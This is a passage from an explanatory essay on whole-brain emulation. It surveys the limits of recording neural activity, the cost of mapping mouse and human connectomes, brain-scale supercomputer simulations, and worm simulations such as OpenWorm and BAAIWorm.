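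All these recordings rely on engineered neurons that glow as calcium enters them, and the glow is slow. With one widely used indicator it takes about 60 milliseconds to reach half its peak and another 150 to fade by half, while a spike lasts about a millisecond. Newer indicators respond faster, but the microscope must still scan a large volume. The million-neuron recording took two images a second. A neuron firing four times a second, a common estimate of the average in rodent cortex, would fire about twice per image. (Elsewhere the same source gives the speed as 6 to 10 images a second, which would still blur fast bursts.)

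A newer method, voltage imaging, directly measures the voltage across a neuron's membrane and can detect single spikes. Researchers have used it to record just over 300 neurons in mouse cortex for more than twenty minutes, at 400 images a second. The signals are faint, so the microscope needs bright light, which damages cells.

Recordings from people are far smaller. In one set of brain operations, surgeons inserted a fine probe covered in electrodes and recorded about 100 neurons at a time, usually for 10 to 20 minutes.

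The number of neurons that researchers can record at once has doubled roughly every five years since the 1950s, and has grown faster since optical methods arrived. At a doubling every five years, going from one million neurons to the 70 million in a mouse brain would take about thirty years. But the trend may not continue that far, because the remaining obstacles are partly physical.

### Why a whole mammal is so much harder

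Brain tissue scatters light, so an ordinary fluorescence microscope can image only 0.2 to 0.3 millimetres deep. Two-photon microscopes use infrared light, which scatters less, and reach 0.6 to 0.8 millimetres. Three-photon microscopes reach 1 to 1.3 millimetres, but they heat the tissue more. A mouse brain has the same volume as a cube about 7.6 millimetres on each side, and the middle of a human brain is more than 40 millimetres from the top.

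Speed is a problem even near the surface. The laser in these microscopes scans one point at a time, so recording more neurons leaves less time and less light for each. Rupprecht (2021) analyzed public datasets and found that recordings became noisier as the number of neurons rose from hundreds to thousands, unless researchers took fewer images per second. A stronger laser would reduce the noise but also heat and damage the cells.

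Electrodes avoid the problem of scattered light but record only nearby neurons. Covering a whole human brain would take so many implants that they would injure the tissue being measured.

Ultrasound is the most interesting alternative to light, because it travels much further through tissue. At high enough frequencies it could in theory distinguish single neurons, and the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* suggests it might eventually cover a brain as large as a mouse's. Experiments so far resolve only about a tenth of a millimetre, and the best calcium sensor for ultrasound takes 3.5 seconds to reach half its signal. The same report predicts that complete single-neuron recordings of the human brain will remain permanently out of reach. That is a strong claim for a technology forecast, but no existing method comes close to justifying a more hopeful one.

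Mapping dead tissue has no such limit, because researchers can spend as many years on it as they need.

### Learning the rule in small animals

This difference is why current plans start with small animals. Researchers would first record nearly all the neurons in a worm, a larval zebrafish or a fly while switching individual cells on and off with light. They would then preserve the same animal's brain and map its wiring and as many of its molecules as possible. They would use both datasets to train a model to predict how a neuron or synapse behaves from how it looks. If the predictions were accurate in animals the model wasn't trained on, they would apply it to the connectome of a mouse, and eventually a human.

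If the plan doesn't work, researchers can find out early and at little expense. A rule that can't predict activity in a second zebrafish won't work in a mouse. Researchers could also use small animals to test which details matter, by adding neuropeptides or gap junctions to a model and checking whether its predictions improve.

The weakest step is extrapolating from worms and flies to mammals. Worm neurons mostly use graded signals instead of spikes, and a fly's brain is organised very differently from a mouse's. The larval zebrafish is a better intermediate case because it is a vertebrate with spiking neurons. Even a rule that fits mouse synapses may need recalibrating for primates, because Wildenberg and colleagues (2020) found that neurons in macaque cortex receive two to five times fewer synaptic inputs than their counterparts in mice.

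Researchers have ways to recalibrate the rule. Holler and colleagues' result came from mouse tissue, so that part of the rule doesn't have to be extrapolated from flies. Surgeons sometimes remove pieces of living human brain, and laboratories can keep the tissue alive long enough to measure its neurons and the connections between them. But very few datasets combine activity and wiring from the same animal, and those that do often lack the molecular labels the rule would need.

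### Copying a brain that is still alive

All of this assumes that the original brain is dead and sliced by the time the model runs. In the review *Building digital twin brains at the limits of measurement* (Nature Reviews Electrical Engineering, 2026), a team led by Ruohan Zhang at the University of Warwick considers a different goal, a "digital twin" of a living person's brain that stays up to date as the person changes.

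The University of Warwick's *How close are we to building a digital copy of the human*, which announced the review, describes the review's central idea as a "measurement-defined emulation scale". The scale ranks a digital twin by how fine the measurements behind it are, how much of the brain they cover, and how often researchers can repeat them, rather than by its number of neurons.

To build a twin of a human brain, the team proposes combining several imperfect sources of data. Electron microscopy would give full detail in a few small regions, statistical maps would describe cell types and circuits more broadly, and MRI scans would help fit the model to one person. The team would then use later measurements to correct the twin when its predictions were wrong.

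The Brighter Side of News' *Creating a digital copy of the human brain faces a bigger problem* describes a 2025 experiment on macaques in which a model took in recordings from electrodes on the brain's surface, updated itself in real time and distinguished waking from anaesthesia. According to the article, the review it covers classes today's systems as only partial counterparts of the brains they represent.

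The proposal is realistic about what can be measured in a living person, but the resulting twin would lack much of the detail of that person's brain. Electron microscopy needs preserved tissue, so the finest detail would have to come mostly from other people or from small surgical samples. The twin would match the individual only at the coarse level that MRI can resolve. Statistical rules would supply most of its connections, so it would also fail the minimal standard for a brain emulation. It might still be valuable in medicine, but it would not be a step towards copying a person's memories unless those memories turned out to be visible in an MRI scan, which is very unlikely.

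### Reading a memory from a dead brain

The most direct test of whether structure is enough would be to examine a preserved brain and work out something the animal had learned. Aspirational Neuroscience, which awards prizes for research on how brains store memories, has offered $100,000 to the first team that decodes a non-trivial memory from a static connectome. For example, a team might have to work out a songbird's song from the wiring of the brain region that controls its singing, without having heard the bird. The organisation had not announced a winner by the end of 2025.

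The unclaimed prize is only weak evidence that the task is impossible, because hardly anyone has yet mapped the relevant circuits in an animal whose memories they could check. Neuroscientists are divided on whether preserved structure is enough, and in one survey they typically put the chance at about 40 percent. A winning entry would show that at least one kind of memory leaves a readable trace in the wiring. Running the whole brain would also require knowing the rules by which its neurons respond and its synapses change.

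## Can the wiring of a whole mammalian brain be mapped?

Inferring how neurons behave from how they look requires a complete map of the neurons first, and nobody has one for any mammal. The main obstacle is the cost of human labour. A complete mouse connectome looks achievable in the next couple of decades, perhaps sooner if software does nearly all the proofreading. A human brain has more than two thousand times the volume of a mouse's, and mapping one down to its synapses would require further large improvements that nobody has demonstrated.

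### From tissue to wiring diagram

After fixing the brain, researchers stain it so that fine details show up under an electron microscope. Electrons don't travel far into tissue, so it has to be cut into extremely thin slices. For the largest mouse map so far, researchers cut a cubic millimetre into 25,000 slices, according to *Cientistas revelam o mapa mais detalhado do cérebro de um mamífero*, an article in the Brazilian magazine Superinteressante. That makes each slice about 40 nanometres (millionths of a millimetre) thick.

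At that thickness, a whole mouse brain would give close to 200,000 slices, each far larger. Marblestone and Payne, who are promoting a rival method, write in *Mapping the Brain for Alignment* that this poses "massive unsolved sample processing challenges". One variation avoids handling loose slices by scanning the surface of a block, removing a thin layer, and scanning again. Innovate UK's *World-first map of a male fly brain a win for neuroscience* reports that seven electron microscopes took a year to image one fly's brain and nerve cord this way.

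Software has to line up the images in a three-dimensional stack before it can trace the neurons. *ConnectomeBench* (2025), a test of whether language models can help with proofreading, mentions missing or damaged slices and uneven staining as problems. Thin axons are especially hard to follow. If the software wrongly merges two neurons and proofreaders miss the error, the map shows one cell with the synapses of both.

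### The two largest samples

The mouse sample came from the visual cortex. Before researchers removed it, microscopes recorded its activity while the mouse watched films and YouTube clips. More than 150 scientists worked on the project for seven years, and the data fill 1.6 petabytes (1.6 million gigabytes).

Published accounts disagree about how finished this map is. *ConnectomeBench* reports about 200,000 proofread neurons. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* counts about 120,000 neurons, along with the 523 million synapses, and says proofreading is still under way on a small fraction of them. The second account is much more believable. Schons says correcting one mouse neuron can take 40 hours or more. At 40 hours each, 200,000 neurons would take about 4,000 person-years, nearly four times what 150 people could do in seven years if they did nothing else.

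The human sample is a slab of temporal cortex that surgeons removed from a patient with epilepsy. It is 0.17 millimetres thick and has a volume of about 1.05 cubic millimetres. Software found about 16,000 cells and 150 million synapses in it, but the original release included only 104 fully proofread neurons. Proofreading each one took an expert more than three and a half hours.

The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* gives this sample's share of the human brain as 0.00007 percent in one place and 0.000001 percent in another. A human brain has a volume of 1 to 1.4 million cubic millimetres, so the sample's 1.05 cubic millimetres is 0.000075 to 0.000105 percent of it, or about one part in a million. The first figure is nearly right. The second is about a hundred times too small, probably because someone wrote the fraction 0.000001 as a percentage.

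### What it costs to map a neuron

The original worm connectome, published in 1986, cost about $16,500 per neuron in today's money, or about $5 million for the whole animal. Balwit's *Barcoding Brains* puts the cost of the fruit fly connectome at more than $40 million, or about $285 for each of the fly's 140,000 neurons. Recent larval zebrafish projects cost roughly $100 per neuron.

The cost has fallen 165-fold in about forty years, halving roughly every five years. But these are all small animals with small neurons. Proofreading a fly neuron takes 20 to 30 minutes, and a mouse neuron has far more branches to check. Schons's figure of about $1,000 per neuron for rodents covers proofreading alone.

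The most thorough estimate for mapping a whole mouse brain comes from a 2023 study by Wellcome, a British foundation that funds health research. It assumed that 20 electron microscopes would run continuously for about five years. Schons gives its figures as $200 to 300 million for imaging and $7 to 21 billion for proofreading, with the whole job taking up to 17 years. *A roadmap to scale connectomics to entire mammalian brains* (Payne, 2024) adds another cost from the same study, about $800 million for aligning the images and tracing the neurons by computer. Andrew Payne founded E11 Bio, a non-profit in California that develops cheaper mapping methods.

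Wellcome's summary, *Scaling up connectomics*, recommends a whole mouse connectome as a goal for the next 10 to 15 years, but notes that costs and dates are uncertain. It estimates that manual proofreading might take about 100,000 person-years with the technology of the time, or about three hours for each of 70 million neurons. At 40 hours each, the total would be 1.4 million person-years. The gap probably reflects different standards for a finished neuron, since checking the main branches takes far less time than checking every small branch. Given this gap, $21 billion is not a safe upper limit for the cost of thorough manual proofreading.

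### Expanding the tissue

An ordinary light microscope can't separate objects closer than about 200 nanometres, and many of the structures that matter are 10 or 20 times smaller. Expansion microscopy gets round this limit by enlarging the tissue. Researchers soak it in a gel much like the absorbent material in nappies, and the gel attaches to the proteins. When they rinse the sample, negative charges along the gel repel one another, so the gel swells and spreads the proteins out while keeping their arrangement. At twenty times the original width, two points that were 10 nanometres apart are 200 nanometres apart, just far enough for a light microscope to distinguish them. A mouse brain enlarged this much would fill about three and a half litres.

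Expanding brain tissue before imaging it mainly makes the imaging cheaper. An electron microscope costs about $1 million or more and needs a vibration-free room. Payne estimates that light microscopes could match its resolution and speed on expanded tissue at a tenth of the cost. Fluorescent dyes can also mark particular proteins in expanded tissue, so maps made this way could include some of the chemistry that electron microscope images leave out.

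Researchers have traced neurons densely in small pieces of expanded mouse cortex. In separate work, they have imaged entire mouse brains much faster than electron microscopes could, but at lower resolution. Nobody has yet imaged a whole mouse brain finely enough to trace every neuron, and large pieces of tissue tend to distort as they swell.

### Protein barcodes

E11 Bio's method, called PRISM, aims to cut the cost of proofreading by making neurons easier to tell apart. Harmless engineered viruses deliver the barcodes to the brain by causing each neuron to produce a random subset of 18 protein tags. Researchers then expand the tissue and wash it with fluorescent antibodies that stick to the tags, giving each neuron its own combination of colours. When the software loses track of an axon, it can look for the same combination on the other side of the gap.

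Each tag is either present or absent, so 18 tags give

2^18 = 262,144 combinations.

In a whole mouse brain, about 270 neurons would share each combination on average, so Balwit's claim that no two cells have the same combination can't be true at that scale. This is less of a problem than it sounds, because tracing mostly requires neighbouring neurons to differ. If all combinations are equally likely, two neurons that touch have a 1 in 262,144 chance of matching.

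Unique codes would help more with rejoining fragments that are far apart. With N neurons and M equally likely codes, the share of neurons whose code also belongs to another neuron is about

1 − e^(−N/M).

For a mouse brain, 27 tags would provide more codes than there are neurons, but about 41 percent of neurons would still share a code with another neuron. Reducing that share to below 1 percent would take 33 tags. Payne expects E11 Bio to reach millions or even billions of combinations.

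In 2024 the team demonstrated barcodes in part of a mouse's hippocampus. Balwit acknowledges that no one yet knows how much human labour the barcodes will save in a large volume.

### Software that checks its own tracing

Google's PATHFINDER is also meant to reduce human proofreading, but without changing the tissue. Its developers trained a neural network on thousands of neurons that people had already checked, so that it learned the shapes of real neurons. When the tracing software proposes joining two fragments, PATHFINDER scores how plausible the resulting neuron looks and rejects implausible joins. Schons says this reduces human proofreading by a factor of about 80. He gives its speed as 67,200 cubic microns of tissue an hour. At that speed, a mouse brain would take about 6.5 million hours, so a project would have to process a great many parts of it at once.

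Other groups have reported large savings. Schmidt, Motta and colleagues (2024), in *RoboEM*, describe a program that follows axons and dendrites as if flying through the tissue. They tested it on mouse and human cortex and estimated its computing cost at about 1/400 of the cost of correcting the same kinds of errors by hand.

The results from a complete nervous system are more modest. Huang, Katz and colleagues (2025), in *Autoproof*, trained a model on the decisions of people who had proofread the map of a male fly's nervous system. The model would have delivered 90 percent of the value of one proofreading procedure at a fifth of the cost. In a second test, the system attached 200,000 loose fragments to neurons, which would have taken a person four years, but this raised the share of connections captured in the map by only 1.3 percentage points.

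These savings aren't directly comparable, because each group measured a different task. But the fly result suggests that the last few percent of a connectome take a disproportionate amount of work. A method that cuts the work of fixing typical errors by a factor of 80 could save much less overall if people still have to fix the hardest ones.

### A mouse brain for $100 million

Schons claimed in 2026 that expansion microscopy, barcodes and PATHFINDER together provide a path to a full mouse map in about five years for $100 million. The low end of the 2023 estimate was more than 70 times higher. Schons's figures match E11 Bio's own target, and E11 Bio's Payne had predicted in December 2024 a mouse connectome within five years and a hundredfold cut in cost. Because both forecasts reflect the company's target, they shouldn't count as independent evidence.

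A rough check is to apply each claimed saving to the 2023 figures:

| Step | 2023 estimate | Claimed saving | Cost after saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imaging | $200–300 million | 10-fold, from expansion and light microscopes | $20–30 million |
| Aligning and tracing | $800 million | 10- to 100-fold, from E11 Bio's choice of software | $8–80 million |
| Proofreading | $7–21 billion | 80-fold, from PATHFINDER | $90–260 million |
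| Total | $8–22 billion | | about $115–370 million |

Later in the same essay, Schons estimates that a first mouse connectome would cost in the low hundreds of millions of dollars and each further one tens of millions. The $100 million total is close to that estimate, at the optimistic end of his range.

Even the higher total assumes that all the savings can be combined, which may not be true. PATHFINDER traces neurons through grey images like those from an electron microscope, while the saving on imaging depends on replacing electron microscopes. E11 Bio has its own software for tracing neurons in coloured images, but nobody has shown that it saves as much labour as PATHFINDER.

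E11 Bio's schedule is another reason for doubt. It calls for roughly ten times more tissue each year for five years, a 100,000-fold increase. If that increase ends at a whole mouse brain, the team would have started from about 0.004 cubic millimetres.

Costs have fallen much more slowly over the long run. A $100 million mouse map would cost about $1.40 per neuron, 700 times less than today's $1,000. If costs kept halving about every five years, reaching that price would take about fifty years, until the mid-2070s. This trend rests on a handful of projects with different animals, so it is a poor guide to what a new method could do. *Comparative prospects of imaging methods for whole-brain mammalian connectomics* (Collins, Huffman and Koene, 2024) suggests that a mouse brain might be feasible to map in the near future. A first map in the 2030s is plausible, but the five-year claim depends on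 several methods working at a scale nobody has tried.

### Who is paying for a mouse connectome

The National Institutes of Health, the main US funder of medical research, launched a programme called BRAIN CONNECTS in 2023. According to Schons, it aims to scan about a thirtieth of a mouse brain by 2028 and to build the infrastructure for a complete wiring diagram, or connectome, by 2033. *Google Research embarks on effort to map a mouse brain* (Januszewski, 2023) announced Google's part in the work. Wellcome's *Scaling up connectomics at the MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology* records a 2024 award to a British team that wants to move from the first vertebrate connectomes to the mouse. Current projects are working on samples of 10 cubic millimetres, about 2 percent of a mouse brain.

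The newest large grant will mostly pay for work other than mapping a whole mammalian brain. In September 2026 the University of Vermont announced a five-year, $19 million project with the University of California San Diego, funded by the National Science Foundation. NEPM's *UVM receives $19M grant to create a national neuroscience hub* (2026) describes a shared observatory where scientists can have many kinds of tissue imaged. Its pilot projects include the eyes of sharks and other species, as well as single-celled organisms.

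Davi Bock, who leads the project, ran the laboratory that took the 21 million images used to map the fruit fly connectome. He also co-wrote *The Mind of a Mouse*, a 2020 paper about what a complete mouse connectome would offer. The Transmitter's *Inside a $19 million effort to expand connectome technology* (2026) reports that he would now rather run smaller projects that compare samples than make another "Mount Everest" connectome. His grant would cover less than a tenth of the lowest cost estimate for imaging one mouse brain with electron microscopes.

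Marblestone and Payne have asked the US Congress for much more, $150 million over five years, to map the brains of a male and a female mouse, a prairie vole, a tree shrew and a naked mole-rat. That is $30 million per brain. They promise the first complete mouse brain by the end of the second year. If the proposal were funded, the pilot sample of 10 cubic millimetres due in the first year would be a good early test of the claimed savings.

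### From a mouse to a human

Small differences in the cost per neuron have enormous consequences for a human brain:

| Cost per neuron | Mouse, 70 million neurons | Human, 86 billion neurons |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $70 billion | $86 trillion |
| $100 | $7 billion | $8.6 trillion |
| $1 | $70 million | $86 billion |
| $0.01 | $700,000 | $860 million |

If each neuron cost as much to map as a zebrafish neuron, a mouse map would be very expensive and a human map would be out of the question. At $1 a neuron, a mouse map would be fairly cheap, but only a rich government or a group of them could afford a human one. Schons estimates that the cost would have to fall to about one cent per neuron for a human connectome to cost around $1 billion.

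He estimates that the first human map will cost about $100 billion, assuming software has essentially automated proofreading by then. He gets this figure by multiplying his mouse estimate by 1,000, roughly the ratio of neurons in the two brains. But imaging and storage costs depend on volume, and a human brain has two to three thousand times the volume of a mouse's, so his figure is probably too low for those steps. It is also more than the tens of billions for which he hopes to build an entire first human emulation.

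Some of the savings may not apply to human brains. Neurons have to make E11 Bio's protein tags while alive, which means putting engineered viruses throughout a living brain. Researchers can do this to a mouse they are about to kill, but it would be very hard to justify in a human donor.

If the images divide the brain into cubes 10 nanometres wide and store two bytes for each, a cubic millimetre contains 10^15 cubes and takes up 2 petabytes. A mouse brain then needs about 1 exabyte of storage (1,000 petabytes), and a human brain needs 2 to 2.8 zettabytes (2 to 2.8 million petabytes). Using cubes 25 nanometres wide would reduce the human total to between 128 and 180 exabytes, but the finest axons would be harder to follow.

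Payne says that storing the raw images of one mouse brain in the cloud would cost more than $1 billion, ten times the target price of the whole map. He proposes compressing the images as they come off the microscope. Existing methods can shrink them by up to 128 times, which would reduce the total for a human brain to roughly 16 to 22 exabytes. If a project also discards the originals, nobody can retrace them later with better software.

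The Allen Institute considers a whole mouse brain a reasonable target for electron microscopy, but thinks a whole human brain is impossible because of the data required. For the human brain, it is instead trying to map most of the large, insulated axons at lower resolution. SYNAPSE, a collaboration of about ten X-ray facilities in Asia and the Pacific, plans to image an entire human brain at a resolution of 300 nanometres. It can already image a cubic millimetre a minute, fast enough to cover a human brain in two or three years. Neither project would show individual synapses, so neither would produce a connectome. Even this coarser mapping is at an early stage, since nobody has yet followed a single axon from end to end through the white matter that links distant parts of the human brain.

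## Are computers large enough to run a model the size of a human brain?

The largest supercomputers have enough memory and processing power to run 86 billion point neurons, and two teams in China have done it. Matching the brain's speed is harder, since the Fudan University model ran at least 65 times slower than a real brain. Modelling that many neurons in full electrical detail would still exceed the capacity of any existing machine. Because nobody has a human connectome, every human-sized model so far has used wiring generated by statistical rules.

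### What the computer does at each step

A simulation divides time into short steps, often a tenth of a millisecond. At each step the computer updates every neuron and delivers any spikes. Most very large models use a point neuron called leaky integrate-and-fire, whose voltage V changes by

V(next) = V + (dt/τ) × (V_rest − V + R × I),

where dt is the length of the step, V_rest is the voltage the cell settles at without input, I is the current arriving through its synapses, R is the cell's electrical resistance, and τ sets how quickly charge leaks away. If V reaches the threshold, the neuron fires and V resets.

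That takes only a few arithmetic operations. Delivering the spike is more work, because the computer has to look up every synapse the neuron makes, find its strength and delay, and add current to each receiving neuron at the right later step. Sandberg and Bostrom give the cost of simulating one second of activity as roughly

cost = c_U × N/dt + c_P × F × N × p,

where N is the number of neurons, F their average firing rate and p the number of synapses each one makes. The cost of one update is c_U, and the cost of carrying one spike across one synapse is c_P. With steps of 0.1 milliseconds, each neuron needs 10,000 updates a second. If it has 10,000 synapses and fires once a second, it also needs 10,000 deliveries, and at seven spikes a second it needs 70,000.

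### Why moving data is the slow part

A processor can add two numbers much faster than it can fetch them from memory. The neurons that receive a spike are scattered across memory, and each fetch supplies only enough data for a little arithmetic. *Digital Twin Brain* (2023), which describes a platform for human-sized models, puts the bottleneck in memory size, memory access and communication between processors. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* agrees that memory and communication now limit mammal-sized models more than raw processing power does. (Engineers hope that neuromorphic chips will ease the problem by keeping memory close to the circuits that use it.)

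*CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu et al., 2026) measured the communication problem on LineShine, a supercomputer in Shenzhen. The average message between processors was 357 bytes, but the network links only approach full speed with packets of 4,000 to 8,000 bytes. Messages this small would use about 4 percent of a link's capacity if sent one by one. Each process also had to send its spikes to about 19,000 others on average.

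The team bundled messages that were going the same way. They also made use of the time a real spike takes to travel along an axon. In their model, a spike arrives an average of 76 steps after it leaves, so the computer can send it in the background while doing other work. With these changes, the whole simulation ran 59 to 262 percent faster than it did with a standard communication method.

Even so, the finished simulation ran at 24.4 quadrillion operations a second, or 1.1 percent of the hardware's theoretical peak of about 2.2 quintillion. Adding more processors doesn't fix this. When the team ran half a brain on four times as many nodes (the separate computers that make up the machine), the simulation got 93 percent of the ideal speed-up. With eight times as many, it got 71 percent, because the computer could no longer fit the communication between nodes into the time it spent on other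 work.

### How much computing a human brain needs

The 2008 roadmap estimates what a human brain would need at each level of detail, running in real time:

| Level | What the model represents | Memory (petabytes) | Operations per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Average activity of groups of neurons | 0.05 | 10^15 |
| 4 | Individual spikes | 8 | 10^18 |
| 5 | Ion channels and voltages in parts of each cell | 10 | 10^22 |
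| 6 | Products of metabolism | 1,000 | 10^25 |
| 7 | Proteins | 10,000 | 10^26 |
| 8 | States of protein complexes | 100,000 | 10^27 |
| 9 | Positions of protein complexes | 1 million | 10^30 |
| 10 | Single molecules | 310 billion | 10^43 |

Sandberg and Bostrom meant these as order-of-magnitude estimates, which they turned into dates by assuming that computing would keep getting cheaper. But two of the entries don't follow from the numbers given for them. For level 4, the roadmap assumes 10^15 connections, 10 operations for each and 1,000 steps a second, which gives 10^19 operations a second, ten times the printed figure. For level 5, it assumes 1,000 operations per compartment per millisecond but multiplies by 10,000 steps a second instead of 1,000 milliseconds, so that entry is probably ten times too high. With both corrections, going from spiking models to detailed electrical models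 takes about 100 times as many operations, rather than the 10,000 times implied by the printed table.

The 2025 report has newer figures for the mouse. It estimates that each neuron needs 0.3 to 4 million operations a second and 15 to 30 kilobytes of memory, with the range covering point neurons and neurons of five compartments. Multiplying by 86 billion gives

- 2.6 × 10^16 to 3.4 × 10^17 operations a second;
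- 1.3 to 2.6 petabytes of memory.

LineShine's 22,680 nodes have a combined peak of about 2.7 × 10^18 operations a second and 13 petabytes of memory. This is eight times the higher figure for the arithmetic a human brain model needs, and five times the higher figure for memory. A mouse brain model needs 1 to 2 terabytes, which would fit on four to eight of the largest graphics processors (GPUs), each with 288 gigabytes. A human brain model would need 4,500 to 9,000 of these GPUs for memory alone.

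These arithmetic figures are well below the roadmap's for level 4, probably because the roadmap counts computation for every synapse at every time step. Most simulators update a synapse only when a spike arrives. Simulating a body and a convincing virtual world would add little. Sandberg and Bostrom estimate about 100 trillion operations a second for the body and several hundred trillion for the surroundings, together a few percent of the lower figure scaled up from the mouse.

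Scaling up from the mouse assumes that simulating a human neuron takes the same computing resources as simulating a mouse neuron, which may not be true. Xinhua's *Study finds individual human brain cells capable of complex computations* (2026) reports that Israeli and Dutch researchers used computer models to find that single human neurons can perform more complex computations than those of other mammals. If a faithful model has to capture this, it will need more arithmetic per neuron. But if human neurons receive fewer inputs than mouse neurons, as those in macaque cortex do, the model will need less memory for each one.

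The biggest uncertainty is still how detailed each neuron has to be. A model with five compartments per neuron fits on today's machines, at least in theory. The roadmap's level 5 gives each neuron 10,000 compartments and, even by the corrected figure, needs 10^21 operations a second, about 370 times LineShine's peak. The memory requirement barely rises between levels 4 and 5, so processing speed would become a serious limit again for detailed neurons.

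### Human-sized runs from 2005 to 2026

In 2005, Eugene Izhikevich, a computational neuroscientist, ran a model with 100 billion neurons and a quadrillion synapses on only 27 processors. Simulating one second took 50 days. The processors could not store that many synapses, so the program recomputed each neuron's connections whenever it needed them. Sandberg and Bostrom considered this method "rather ill suited for brain emulation". An emulation would have to store a real brain's particular connections, because they can't be regenerated from a short set of rules as a random network's can.

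*Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain* (2022), the first version of the Fudan University team's paper, describes a model with 47.8 trillion synapses. The model ran 65 times slower than real time when its neurons fired about 7 times a second on average, and 119 times slower at 30 times a second, so a minute of brain activity took one to two hours. A slow emulation could still count as an emulation, but it couldn't hold a conversation or control a robot.

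The Fudan simulation's slowdown less than doubled when the firing rate rose fourfold, so much of the computing time did not depend on spikes. A linear extrapolation from the two results suggests that even a simulated brain with no spikes would have run nearly 50 times slower than real time.

The LineShine model, which Feng and colleagues announced in September 2026, also has 86 billion neurons but about twice as many synapses (100 trillion). Its main computation took about 49 minutes. The paper's text doesn't include how many seconds of brain activity this covered, so readers can't tell from it whether the model ran faster than Fudan's.

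Brain scans supplied only the outline of the LineShine model. One kind of MRI scan determined how many neurons to put in each small block of tissue, and another set the odds of a connection between any two blocks. The 70 billion neurons outside the cortex share 1,536 blocks, about 46 million to a block. The program drew synapse strengths and delays at random. The synapses never change, because the team judged that biologists don't yet know enough about plasticity to model it across a whole brain.

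The LineShine software can also regenerate its synapses as needed, as Izhikevich's did. In a test on less than 1 percent of the brain, this and a more compact index cut memory use to 21.8 percent of the original. But regeneration works only while the synapses stay fixed. If the model learned, the computer would have to store the changes.

### More realistic neurons on Fugaku

The Japanese supercomputer Fugaku has run a much smaller model with more realistic neurons. SciTechDaily's *Scientists Built a Digital Mouse Brain and It’s Wildly Realistic* describes a simulation of the whole mouse cortex with nearly ten million neurons, 26 billion synapses and 86 connected regions. The biological details came from the Allen Institute's databases of cell types and connections between regions. Like earlier large rodent models, it was built without a full connectome to copy.

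The run used 145,728 of Fugaku's nodes, according to Feng and colleagues. At the same speed and level of detail, a human brain would need about 9,000 times as many. Anton Arkhipov of the Allen Institute, who worked on the project, said it gave the team confidence that "much larger models are not only possible, but achievable". This is reasonable as a claim about software, but a 9,000-fold increase in hardware would be hard to achieve.

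An IBM supercomputer had already simulated 22 million neurons by 2006, each with six compartments, so the advance here was not in the number of neurons either. The IBM machine took 5,942 seconds to simulate one second of activity.

### The JUPITER projection

Researchers at the Jülich Research Centre in Germany and their Italian colleagues plan to run a network the size of the human cortex on JUPITER, Europe's exascale supercomputer. The largest simulation in their paper, *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs* (Golosio, Tiddia and colleagues, 2025), had 230 million neurons and 2.6 trillion synapses and ran on 1,024 GPUs of another machine, Leonardo in Italy. Tangermann, in *Scientists Preparing to Simulate Human Brain on Supercomputer*, wrote that they had already demonstrated that a cortex-sized network could run on JUPITER, which is more than the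 paper claims.

For larger networks, researchers had four processors build their own shares of the network as if thousands of others were doing the same, and measured the memory and time this took. These tests did not simulate neurons firing. From the measurements, they projected that the JUPITER supercomputer could hold 20 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses. No full-size run on JUPITER appears to have been published since.

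Golosio and colleagues estimate that the whole Leonardo supercomputer could hold a network with 35 trillion connections, about a tenth of the number in the human cortex. By that estimate, even the projected network, with 100 trillion connections, would have less than a third as many as the cortex.

Their test network has 11,250 inputs per neuron, far more than the Fudan or LineShine models, but it doesn't reproduce the brain's anatomy, since any neuron can connect to any other. Jülich researchers built a far smaller model around the structure of one human cortical hemisphere, with 3.5 million neurons and 42 billion synapses, according to EBRAINS's *Spiking neural networks reach a new level*.

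### Size without a brain's wiring

Thomas Nowotny, a physicist at the University of Sussex, told New Scientist that even if researchers can make simulations the size of a brain, "we can't make simulations of the brain". The connections in the LineShine model, for example, depend on a random seed, the starting number from which a computer generates its random choices. Changing the seed would change an enormous number of the 100 trillion connections, but the model would presumably still pass every test that Feng and colleagues applied. Reshuffling a person's connections in the same way, keeping only the averages for each block, would almost certainly erase their memories and skills.

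Brain-sized random networks can still be useful for studying effects that depend on size. Markus Diesmann, who leads the Jülich team, says that large networks can do qualitatively different things from small ones, and only a large simulation can test that directly. The medical uses are less certain. Feng and colleagues present their model as a way to study epilepsy, but as evidence they compare only the spikes from 5,638 simulated neurons in an epileptic and a normal condition. They don't check either pattern against recordings from patients, and they acknowledge a mismatch between the output of spiking models and real brain scans.

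If point neurons were enough for emulation, a team with a human connectome could probably start with existing machines. At the roadmap's 8 bytes per synapse, storing 100 trillion synapses individually would take 0.8 petabytes, and storing a quadrillion would take 8 petabytes. LineShine could hold either. The software isn't ready, though, because it still lacks two necessary features that Golosio and colleagues list as future work: loading a complete connectome from a file efficiently, and letting connections grow and disappear in a model spread across many GPUs.

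## What have the worm and fruit fly models shown?

Researchers already have finished connectomes for the worm and the fruit fly, and computers powerful enough to simulate them. If a model built from an animal's wiring can behave as the animal did, it should happen first with these two. So far, worm models reproduce only a few behaviours, and nobody has shown that a fly model works as a whole fly brain does. But fly models have correctly predicted what many individual neurons do, including some things biologists didn't know.

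### Forty years with a worm's wiring

The 1986 worm connectome combines the wiring of five worms into one diagram. According to the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, its makers traced neurons with coloured pens on printed micrographs of three adult hermaphrodites, a larva and an adult male. Other teams have since mapped about ten individual worms, so wiring is no longer the main thing missing.

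OpenWorm, an open-source project that began in 2011, is the best-known attempt to simulate a working worm from its wiring. It models neurons, muscles and a body, and the virtual worm can crawl in a basic way. Signals pass from the neurons to the body but not back, so the worm can't sense anything it touches. Unlike real worms, it doesn't follow smells, look for a comfortable temperature or learn. The team also had to guess much of how the cells behave electrically, because biologists have directly measured only a few of the worm's ion channels. The team estimated the rest from similar channels in other species.

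In 2024 Zhao and colleagues introduced BAAIWorm, which builds on OpenWorm's cell shapes and body and adds the missing feedback. Its virtual worm zigzags towards an attractive chemical, and it struggles to move forward if the team deletes its synapses or gap junctions, so the network contributes to the behaviour. But the model has only 136 neurons, 45 percent of the total, and the team checked just five of them against electrical recordings from real cells. The team also adjusted the properties of the synapses until the model's activity resembled recordings from worms. Different settings can produce the same activity, so a good match with those recordings is weak evidence that the synapses are right.

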